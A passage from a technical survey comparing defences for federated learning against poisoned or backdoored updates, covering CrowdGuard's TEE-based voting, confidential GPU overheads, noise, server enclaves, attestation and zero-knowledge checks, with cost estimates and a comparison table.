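*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that the performance loss on a single B200 depended heavily on the software, ranging from under 1% with a patched version to 39% with a standard one. Training on eight GPUs took 11–13% longer with the paper's recommended settings and 24% longer with 8-bit numbers. Both authors work for Confidential.ai, which probably has a commercial interest in low figures, though they report the high ones too.

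They found that confidential mode hardly slows the GPU's calculations. The delays occur when data or commands cross an encrypted connection:

- Each command that the main processor sends to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer.
- Copying data between main memory and the GPU is about 15 to 19 times slower. In one test, the speed fell from 51.6 to 3.5 GB per second.
- GPUs that work together have to encrypt the data they exchange, which reduces their bandwidth by 10–18%.

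Slow copying matters little when a company loads one language model and runs it for days, but CrowdGuard loads every client's model, uses it once and discards it. In the closest measured case, Martínez Ibarra and colleagues repeatedly swapped three language models in and out of one H100. Throughput was 45–70% higher without confidential mode, mainly because the GPU spent less time loading models.

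Loading is still quick for a small classifier, since copying twenty models of 10.8 MB each at 3.5 GB per second takes 0.06 seconds. Copying the layer outputs would take about 3 seconds, compared with 0.2 seconds normally, because CrowdGuard's current version calculates the scores on the main processor, which needs all 10 GB of outputs. The GPU could avoid most of this copying by calculating the distances and returning only those.

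The extra time per command would be modest as well. Suppose each batch of 64 images takes 100 commands. With 40 batches and 21 models, including the global model, the delay is:

40 × 21 × 100 × 12 microseconds ≈ 1 second

These two overheads would raise the GPU time from 12.8 to about 17 seconds, still well below the 29.5 seconds in SGX. This rough estimate leaves out any slowdown of the main processor. The loading time would be more noticeable for language models, since copying 20 models of 16.07 GB each would take about 92 seconds instead of 6.

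### Which clients have a suitable TEE?

Rieger and colleagues consider it reasonable to expect TEEs in a cross-silo federation, whose members have large computing centres. That is plausible for institutions with recent servers, but much less so for other clients:

| Client's hardware | TEE | Could it run CrowdGuard's test? |
|---|---|---|
| Intel server | SGX or TDX, depending on the processor | Yes in SGX, as Rieger and colleagues showed, and probably in TDX |
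| AMD server with SEV-SNP | SEV-SNP | Probably |
| Server with a confidential Nvidia GPU | Nvidia's confidential mode together with TDX or SEV-SNP | Probably, and faster than in SGX |
| New Intel desktop computer | None of Intel's TEEs described here | No |
| Phone or small Arm device | Often TrustZone | Not in its current form |
| Device with Arm CCA | Arm CCA | Possibly |

Even recent servers differ in which trusted execution environments they support. According to Casella, only some of Intel's fourth-generation Xeon processors have TDX, which became generally available in the fifth generation. Hospitals can still buy servers with SGX, but Tom's Hardware reports that Intel's next generation of Xeon processors will be the last to include it.

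Martínez Ibarra and colleagues explain that a confidential GPU such as the H100 also needs a host with TDX or SEV-SNP, so a hospital might have to replace the whole server. It could rent one instead, but its patient records would then leave its premises. Wang and colleagues used a Google Cloud machine with a single H100 and TDX, the configuration Google requires for this service.

Many phones contain TrustZone, but Rieger and colleagues note that vendors restrict who can install programs in it. A hospital or app developer therefore can't simply put CrowdGuard's test there, although this might change.

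TrustZone also has very little memory for such programs. Ait Messaoud and colleagues give a typical limit of 3–5 MB, too small for the 10.8 MB classifier. They stay within it during training by protecting only the most sensitive layers. That wouldn't work for CrowdGuard, because the phone's owner could read every unprotected layer of another client's model.

A phone could load one layer at a time into TrustZone. According to Casella, the PPFL system trains models this way, which causes a threefold delay. But a phone in a group of 100 would still have to download more than 1 GB of other clients' models every round.

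Arm CCA isolates whole virtual machines, so it should avoid TrustZone's tight memory limit. Casella lists CCA among the newer TEEs but measured only TDX, so those results don't show how fast the test would run on CCA.

### Who loses their vote?

Ait Messaoud and colleagues exclude clients without a TEE, so the model learns nothing from their data. Rieger and colleagues suggest accepting updates from these clients but letting only clients with a TEE vote, so the model can still learn from their data.

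This changes the calculation for choosing 50 validating clients, which assumed a random choice from all 1,000. Suppose 300 clients are malicious and all have made sure to get a suitable server, while only 280 of the 700 honest clients have one. Malicious clients then make up 52% of those allowed to vote. The chance that they form a majority of the 50 rises from 0.07% to about 54%, even though the number of malicious clients hasn't changed.

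The votes could also be biased without any malicious voters. Suppose only a few rural clinics treat a certain tropical disease, and they cannot vote because none of them has a TEE. The voting hospitals have no images of the disease, so they could miss a backdoor whose side effects appear mainly in those images. They might also reject the clinics' honest updates, because a model trained on unfamiliar cases can look suspicious. The global model would then get worse at recognising the disease.

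CrowdGuard accepted honest models trained on very unusual data in its own tests. But Rieger and colleagues list no experiment in which only some clients voted, so the tests don't show whether CrowdGuard would treat the clinics fairly.

A federation of 20 hospitals could reduce this bias by buying suitable servers for the members that lack them. In a federation of phones, the votes would come only from phones with a suitable TEE, probably the newer and more expensive ones. If the federation were training a shared keyboard model, these phones would vote on updates trained on slang their owners never use.

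## Can the same protection be had another way?

CrowdGuard lets clients test one another's updates without reading them, but only if no client's enclave is compromised. A federation that doubts that the enclaves are secure can add noise to the updates, move the whole check to the server's enclave, attest each client's own training or use cryptography. Each of these options lacks part of CrowdGuard's test. BaFFLe also lacks part of it, since it tests only the combined model.

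### Adding noise

Zhao and colleagues have the server add random noise to each average of updates before clients test it. The noise is meant to provide client-level differential privacy, so that a validating client can't tell whether a particular client took part in the round.

Differential privacy limits how much one client's participation can change the probability of any result, and a number called ε sets the limit. Apart from rare exceptions, taking part can make a result at most about 2.7 times as likely at ε = 1, and about 150 times as likely at ε = 5.

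The server first shortens any update whose length exceeds a limit S, so that no client can contribute more than that. It then calculates:

sub-model = global model + (1/K) × (sum of the shortened updates + noise)

The noise on each weight of the sub-model has a standard deviation of σ × S / K, where K is the number of updates in the average. A larger σ gives stronger privacy. With S = 15 and σ = 1, the standard deviation is 0.15 for an average of 100 updates, 3 for an average of five and 15 for a single update. Most weights in a trained network are well below 1, so this much noise would make a single update useless for testing.

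Zhao and colleagues used S = 15 but far less noise. They tried noise variances from 0.001 to 0.01 and found no significant loss of accuracy below 0.003. They don't report ε, but even on the most favourable reading of these figures, σ was only about 0.055. An update of the maximum length would then be 18 times as large as the noise in its own direction, so a validating client that knew what to look for could easily detect it. Shorter updates would be harder to detect. The experiment shows that the test can tolerate light noise, but it doesn't show that this much noise protects the clients.

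Noise would also weaken CrowdGuard's test. In the earlier scoring example, an honest model moved a layer's output by 0.20 and a poisoned one by 0.40, which gave the poisoned model a score of +1.00. Suppose noise moves every model's output by another 0.30, at right angles to the original change. The distances become 0.36 for the honest model and 0.50 for the poisoned one, and the poisoned model's score falls to +0.15.

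The server sees every update before adding the noise, and Zhao and colleagues assume that the server is trustworthy. If clients don't trust the server, they can add the noise themselves, but each update then needs enough noise to hide it on its own.

### Moving the check to the server's enclave

Clients can instead send their encrypted updates to an enclave on the server, and the enclave filters and averages them. No client receives another client's update, and a federation of 20 hospitals has one machine to guard instead of 21. But the server's enclave doesn't have the clients' data to test the updates on.

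Mondal, More and colleagues (2021), in *FLATEE*, propose running Multi-Krum in the server's enclave. This filter gives each update a score, the sum of its squared distances from its nearest neighbours, and discards the updates with the highest scores. Suppose five honest clients send differences of 0.10, 0.11, 0.12, 0.15 and −0.40 for one weight, and two malicious clients send 0.20 and 0.21. If the filter expects two malicious clients, it compares each update with its three nearest neighbours:

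| Difference | Sender | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.40 | Honest, with unusual data | 0.781 | Discarded |
| 0.21 | Malicious | 0.012 | Discarded |
| 0.20 | Malicious | 0.009 | Kept |
| 0.10 to 0.15 | Four honest clients | 0.005 or less | Kept |

The filter discards the unusual hospital's update and keeps a poisoned one. An enclave hides the updates from the operator, but it doesn't make the filter work better on non-IID data. Multi-Krum's guarantee covers at most eight malicious clients out of 20, one fewer than in CrowdGuard's default test. Mondal and colleagues acknowledge that their design doesn't by itself solve data poisoning.

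Prakash, Hashemi and colleagues (2020), in *Secure and Fault Tolerant Decentralized Learning*, give the enclave some data to work with. Their system, DiverseFL, works as follows:

1. Before training starts, each client sends the server's enclave 1–3% of its data, with the labels in the same proportions as in its full dataset.
2. In each round, the enclave trains the global model on each client's sample. This produces a "guiding update" for that client.
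3. The enclave accepts a client's real update if it points in broadly the same direction as the guiding update and is between half and twice as long.
4. The enclave averages the accepted updates.

To compare directions, the enclave multiplies the two updates weight by weight, adds the products and checks that the total is positive. Suppose the guiding update is (0.3, −0.1) and the client sends (0.2, 0.1). The total is 0.06 − 0.01 = 0.05, and the client's update is 0.71 times as long as the guiding one, so the enclave accepts it. If a fault reversed the signs of the client's update, the total would be −0.05 and the enclave would reject it.

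DiverseFL compares each client only with itself, so it can tolerate honest clients with unusual data and a majority of faulty clients. In a CIFAR-10 test with five faulty clients out of 23, the model reached 80.8% accuracy, compared with 81.0% for an ideal filter given the list of faulty clients. With 17 faulty clients, both reached 28.5%, probably because the six working clients had images of only a few classes.

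However, Prakash and colleagues designed DiverseFL for honest clients whose machines malfunction, and they didn't test it against backdoors. An attacker could put mislabelled images in its sample, and the guiding update would then contain the backdoor too.

An attacker with an honest sample could still hide a backdoor in its update. Suppose the honest part of the update matches the guiding update, with a length of 1, and the backdoor part is at right angles to it. The total length stays below 2 as long as the backdoor part is shorter than √3 (about 1.7), so the backdoor part could be longer than the honest part and the update would still pass both checks.

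One SGX enclave could prepare guiding updates for 38 to 316 clients without delaying the round, depending on the model and the sample size. The clients in this test were Raspberry Pi 3 computers, which train slowly. Hospital servers would finish training sooner, leaving the enclave less time to prepare the updates.

The samples also give an attacker more to steal. If a client has 2,560 images, as in CrowdGuard's experiments, its sample contains 26 to 77 of them. Anyone who broke into the server's enclave could read those images directly, without an inference attack. But the enclave could also use each client's sample to test the other clients' updates, which Prakash and colleagues didn't try. Twenty samples of 77 images would provide 1,540 images for a test like CrowdGuard's on one machine.

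### What the server's operator can still do

The hardware attacks described earlier also threaten server enclaves. *DIST-FL* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the server's operator can do harm even without breaking the enclave, by blocking messages to it or rolling it back to an older saved state.

The operator can block messages to choose whose updates count. In one CIFAR-10 test, the operator excluded the clients that had images of a certain class, and the model's accuracy on that class fell to 12.5%. An operator that doesn't know in advance which clients to exclude can restart the round with different groups and compare the resulting models.

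Rollback also allows the subtraction attack described earlier, in which the operator averages the same updates with and without one client. Krum exposes updates even more directly, because it adopts one client's model as the new global model. To identify that client, the operator can rerun Krum, leaving out a different client each time, until the result changes. It can then remove that client and repeat the search.

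The full attack is much more practical than the upper limit given by Wu and colleagues suggests. Their limit on the number of runs is a factorial, which would make the attack infeasible with 50 clients. But the runs in successive searches add up rather than multiply, so the operator would need at most about 1,225.

Their remedy, DIST-FL, uses several servers, each with its own enclave. With five servers, the system can tolerate two malicious ones. A round goes as follows:

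1. The enclaves use a shared random number to choose the clients.
2. The clients send their encrypted updates to the servers.
3. The lead server circulates a list of the updates it has received, and the other servers send it any that are missing. It needs confirmation from three of the five servers, at least one of which must be honest.
4. The lead server's enclave averages the updates and records the encrypted result in a shared ledger, which servers can add to but not change. Only then does it release the result.

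If the operator restarts an enclave, the ledger already contains the result for that round, so the enclave won't release a second one. In the CIFAR-10 test, accuracy on the targeted class stayed at 84.0%. Training took about 2,350 seconds, compared with 1,210 seconds for a single enclave.

DIST-FL doesn't make it harder to steal updates from a broken enclave, and may make it easier because more machines receive each update. Krum and similar filters have failed on non-IID data, which makes it hard to accept Wu and colleagues' claim that standard robust aggregation inside the enclave can readily neutralise malicious clients.

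Takagi and Hasegawa prevent rollback with a single server. In each round, randomly chosen clients check the enclave's saved state before the enclave finishes averaging. The operator could get a false state approved only if the draw favoured clients it controls, and Takagi and Hasegawa give one in 100 million as an example of that risk. They designed the method for large federations of phones and similar devices. CrowdGuard's server also runs in an enclave, so it would need rollback protection too.

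### Attesting the client's own training

A federation can also try to ensure that updates come from honest training, instead of testing them afterwards. Quoc and Fetzer (2021), in *SECFL*, run both the clients' training and the server's averaging in SGX enclaves. A policy manager in its own enclave stores the rules the clients have agreed on. It uses attestation to check each client's program and data files, and releases the decryption keys only if they match. Quoc and Fetzer claim that attestation can detect all malicious clients, but they report no measured costs or detection rates.

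*Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* gives measurements for Sentinel, the lighter scheme described earlier. Training runs outside the client's TEE (Arm TrustZone), which only records how the training program runs. On a Raspberry Pi 5, the recording slowed training by 8.7–20.0% and increased memory use by less than 1%. The server checked each report in under 7 milliseconds. Because the server doesn't compare clients with one another, non-IID data cause no false alarms.

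Backdoor accuracy was 0% in every test of Sentinel, while it reached 49.5% with FLTrust, which compares updates with a trusted reference. But all the attacks in these tests interfered with the running program in ways that the recorder checks for. Some redirected the program to a malicious training routine, and others replaced the honest update.

A valid report doesn't prove that the data can be trusted, because the agreed program will train correctly on scans that a hospital has mislabelled. To check the labels, someone would have to look at the scans, which the hospital joined the federation to keep private.

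Attestation still limits the attacker, who can no longer scale up an update or train it to avoid detection. Suppose honest clients send a difference of +0.1 for one weight, and poisoned data produce a difference of +1.0. With one malicious client out of 20, the average rises only from 0.10 to 0.145. With nine, it rises to 0.505, so attestation helps much less when many clients are malicious. A backdoor could also build up over hundreds of rounds, as in the slow attack Neves tested.

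Ait Messaoud and colleagues also protect training in TrustZone, but they do it to hide the most revealing layers from an intruder on the client's device who follows the training procedure and only wants to spy. They needed to protect only the second and fifth layers of LeNet-5 to block both reconstruction and membership inference. An earlier system, DarkneTZ, had to protect four adjoining layers, and training with it took longer. Their method could help a phone owner whose device has malware, but the server can't use it to check whether an update contains a backdoor.

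### Proving that a hidden update passes a check

A client can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that its update passes a check without revealing the update. *Preserving Privacy and Security in Federated Learning* (Nguyen and Thai, 2022) combines such a proof with encryption that lets the server add up updates it can't read. A minimum number of clients must help decrypt the total.

The client checks its model for neurons that stay inactive on ordinary inputs, because a backdoor may use them. It runs test data through the model, removes the least active neuron and measures the accuracy again. If the accuracy drops enough, the model passes, because even its least active neuron contributed to the accuracy. An attacker who knew this could try to build the backdoor into neurons that are also active on ordinary inputs.

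The client then proves that it ran the check correctly:

1. It splits its model into three random-looking parts that add up to the model.
2. It simulates three parties that each hold one part and run the check together, and writes a transcript for each party.
3. It sends the server a commitment to each transcript. A commitment hides the transcript but stops the client from changing it later.
4. A hash of the commitments selects two transcripts for the client to reveal. Two of the three parts reveal nothing about the model.
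5. The server checks that the two transcripts agree with each other.

If the client cheats, at least one pair of transcripts will disagree, and the server has at least a one-in-three chance of seeing that pair. The client therefore repeats the procedure λ times, which reduces its chance of getting away with cheating to:

(2/3)^λ

Seven repetitions reduce the chance of accepting a false proof to about 6%, and nine reduce it to about 3%. For a three-layer network that recognises handwritten digits, a proof with nine repetitions took roughly seven minutes on a laptop processor. The server needed about 3.5 minutes to check proofs from 100 clients. At the same speed, reducing the chance to one in a million would take 35 repetitions and about 27 minutes.

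These error rates are too optimistic for the published algorithm. It selects the transcripts separately in each repetition, and the client calculates the hash itself. A cheating client could therefore redo any repetition it fails, and would need only about 1.5 attempts for each. Using one hash for all the repetitions would prevent this. Even then, a client with a 3% chance of success per proof could keep generating proofs in private until one worked, probably within hours on one laptop.

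The proofs are also large. As described, each transcript contains one part of the model, and each part is as large as the whole model. For the 10.8 MB image classifier, nine repetitions would reveal 18 parts, or about 194 MB. This is close to the 205 MB that each client downloads in a CrowdGuard round with 20 clients.

The work needed to produce a proof depends mainly on how much calculation the proof has to cover. To prove that an update isn't too long, a client needs about one multiplication per weight. The neuron check runs every test image through the network twice, so with 1,000 images it takes about 2,000 multiplications per weight in a simple network. Proving a length limit therefore takes much less work, but the limit stops only crude attacks that scale up the update. A client couldn't prove that it passed CrowdGuard's test, because the test needs the other clients' models and data.

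The timings from Nguyen and Thai are several years old and don't show what current proof systems can do. Wu and colleagues report timings from 2026 for a different technique, multi-party computation, in which several servers calculate a result together without any of them seeing the inputs. With three such parties, training had reached 39% accuracy after 2,097 seconds, whereas DIST-FL reached 84% in about 2,350 seconds. Multi-party computation was slightly faster than DIST-FL for a 0.9 MB model but about four times slower for larger ones. These times include combining the updates but not testing them for backdoors.

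### Which option suits which federation?

The second column assumes that the hardware and the cryptography work as intended.

| Option | Who can read a single update | Whose data test it | What the federation has to trust | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdGuard, by Rieger and colleagues | Only its sender | The other clients' | Every enclave and an honest majority of clients | About 30 seconds per round for 20 models |
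| BaFFLe, by Andreina and colleagues, with secure aggregation | Only its sender | Other clients', used on the combined model | Enough honest validating clients | About 20 MB of compressed downloads per newly selected client |
| Noisy sub-models, by Zhao and colleagues | Its sender and the server | Other clients', used on averages | The server and most testers | 110–190 MB of traffic per round |
| DiverseFL, by Prakash and colleagues | Only its sender | 1–3% of the sender's own | The server's enclave and the clients' honesty | One enclave for 38–316 slow clients |
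| DIST-FL, by Wu and colleagues | Only its sender | Nobody's | Every server enclave and most server operators | 1.9 times the training time with one enclave |
| SecFL, by Quoc and Fetzer | Only its sender | Nobody's | Every enclave and the clients' data | Not reported |
| Sentinel | Its sender and the server | Nobody's | The server, the clients' TEEs and the clients' data | 8.7–20.0% longer training |
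| Zero-knowledge check, by Nguyen and Thai | Only its sender | A test set whose source they don't specify | The cryptography and a server that follows the procedure | Seven minutes per proof for a small network |

The case for CrowdGuard is strongest in a small group of hospitals that have very different patients and trust one another not to open their servers. If the hospitals trust one another's intentions but doubt the equipment, DiverseFL is the better choice because it needs only one enclave and can cope with a majority of faulty machines. Competing banks or drug companies have more reason to keep updates off one another's machines. They could place the server's enclave in a neutral data centre, but they would still need a filter that works on non-IID data.

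DIST-FL suits a federation whose members don't trust any single server operator and can afford several servers. Sentinel is more useful to a company that owns all the devices, such as the sensors in a network, and worries mainly about intruders. The company can see the updates anyway and has no reason to mislabel its own data.

BaFFLe with secure aggregation is more realistic for phones, which can't run CrowdGuard's test in its current form. Adding noise works better with phones than with hospitals, because an average over thousands of clients needs much less of it. Zero-knowledge checks make the most sense for small models in federations that don't want to rely on any chip maker and can wait several minutes between rounds.
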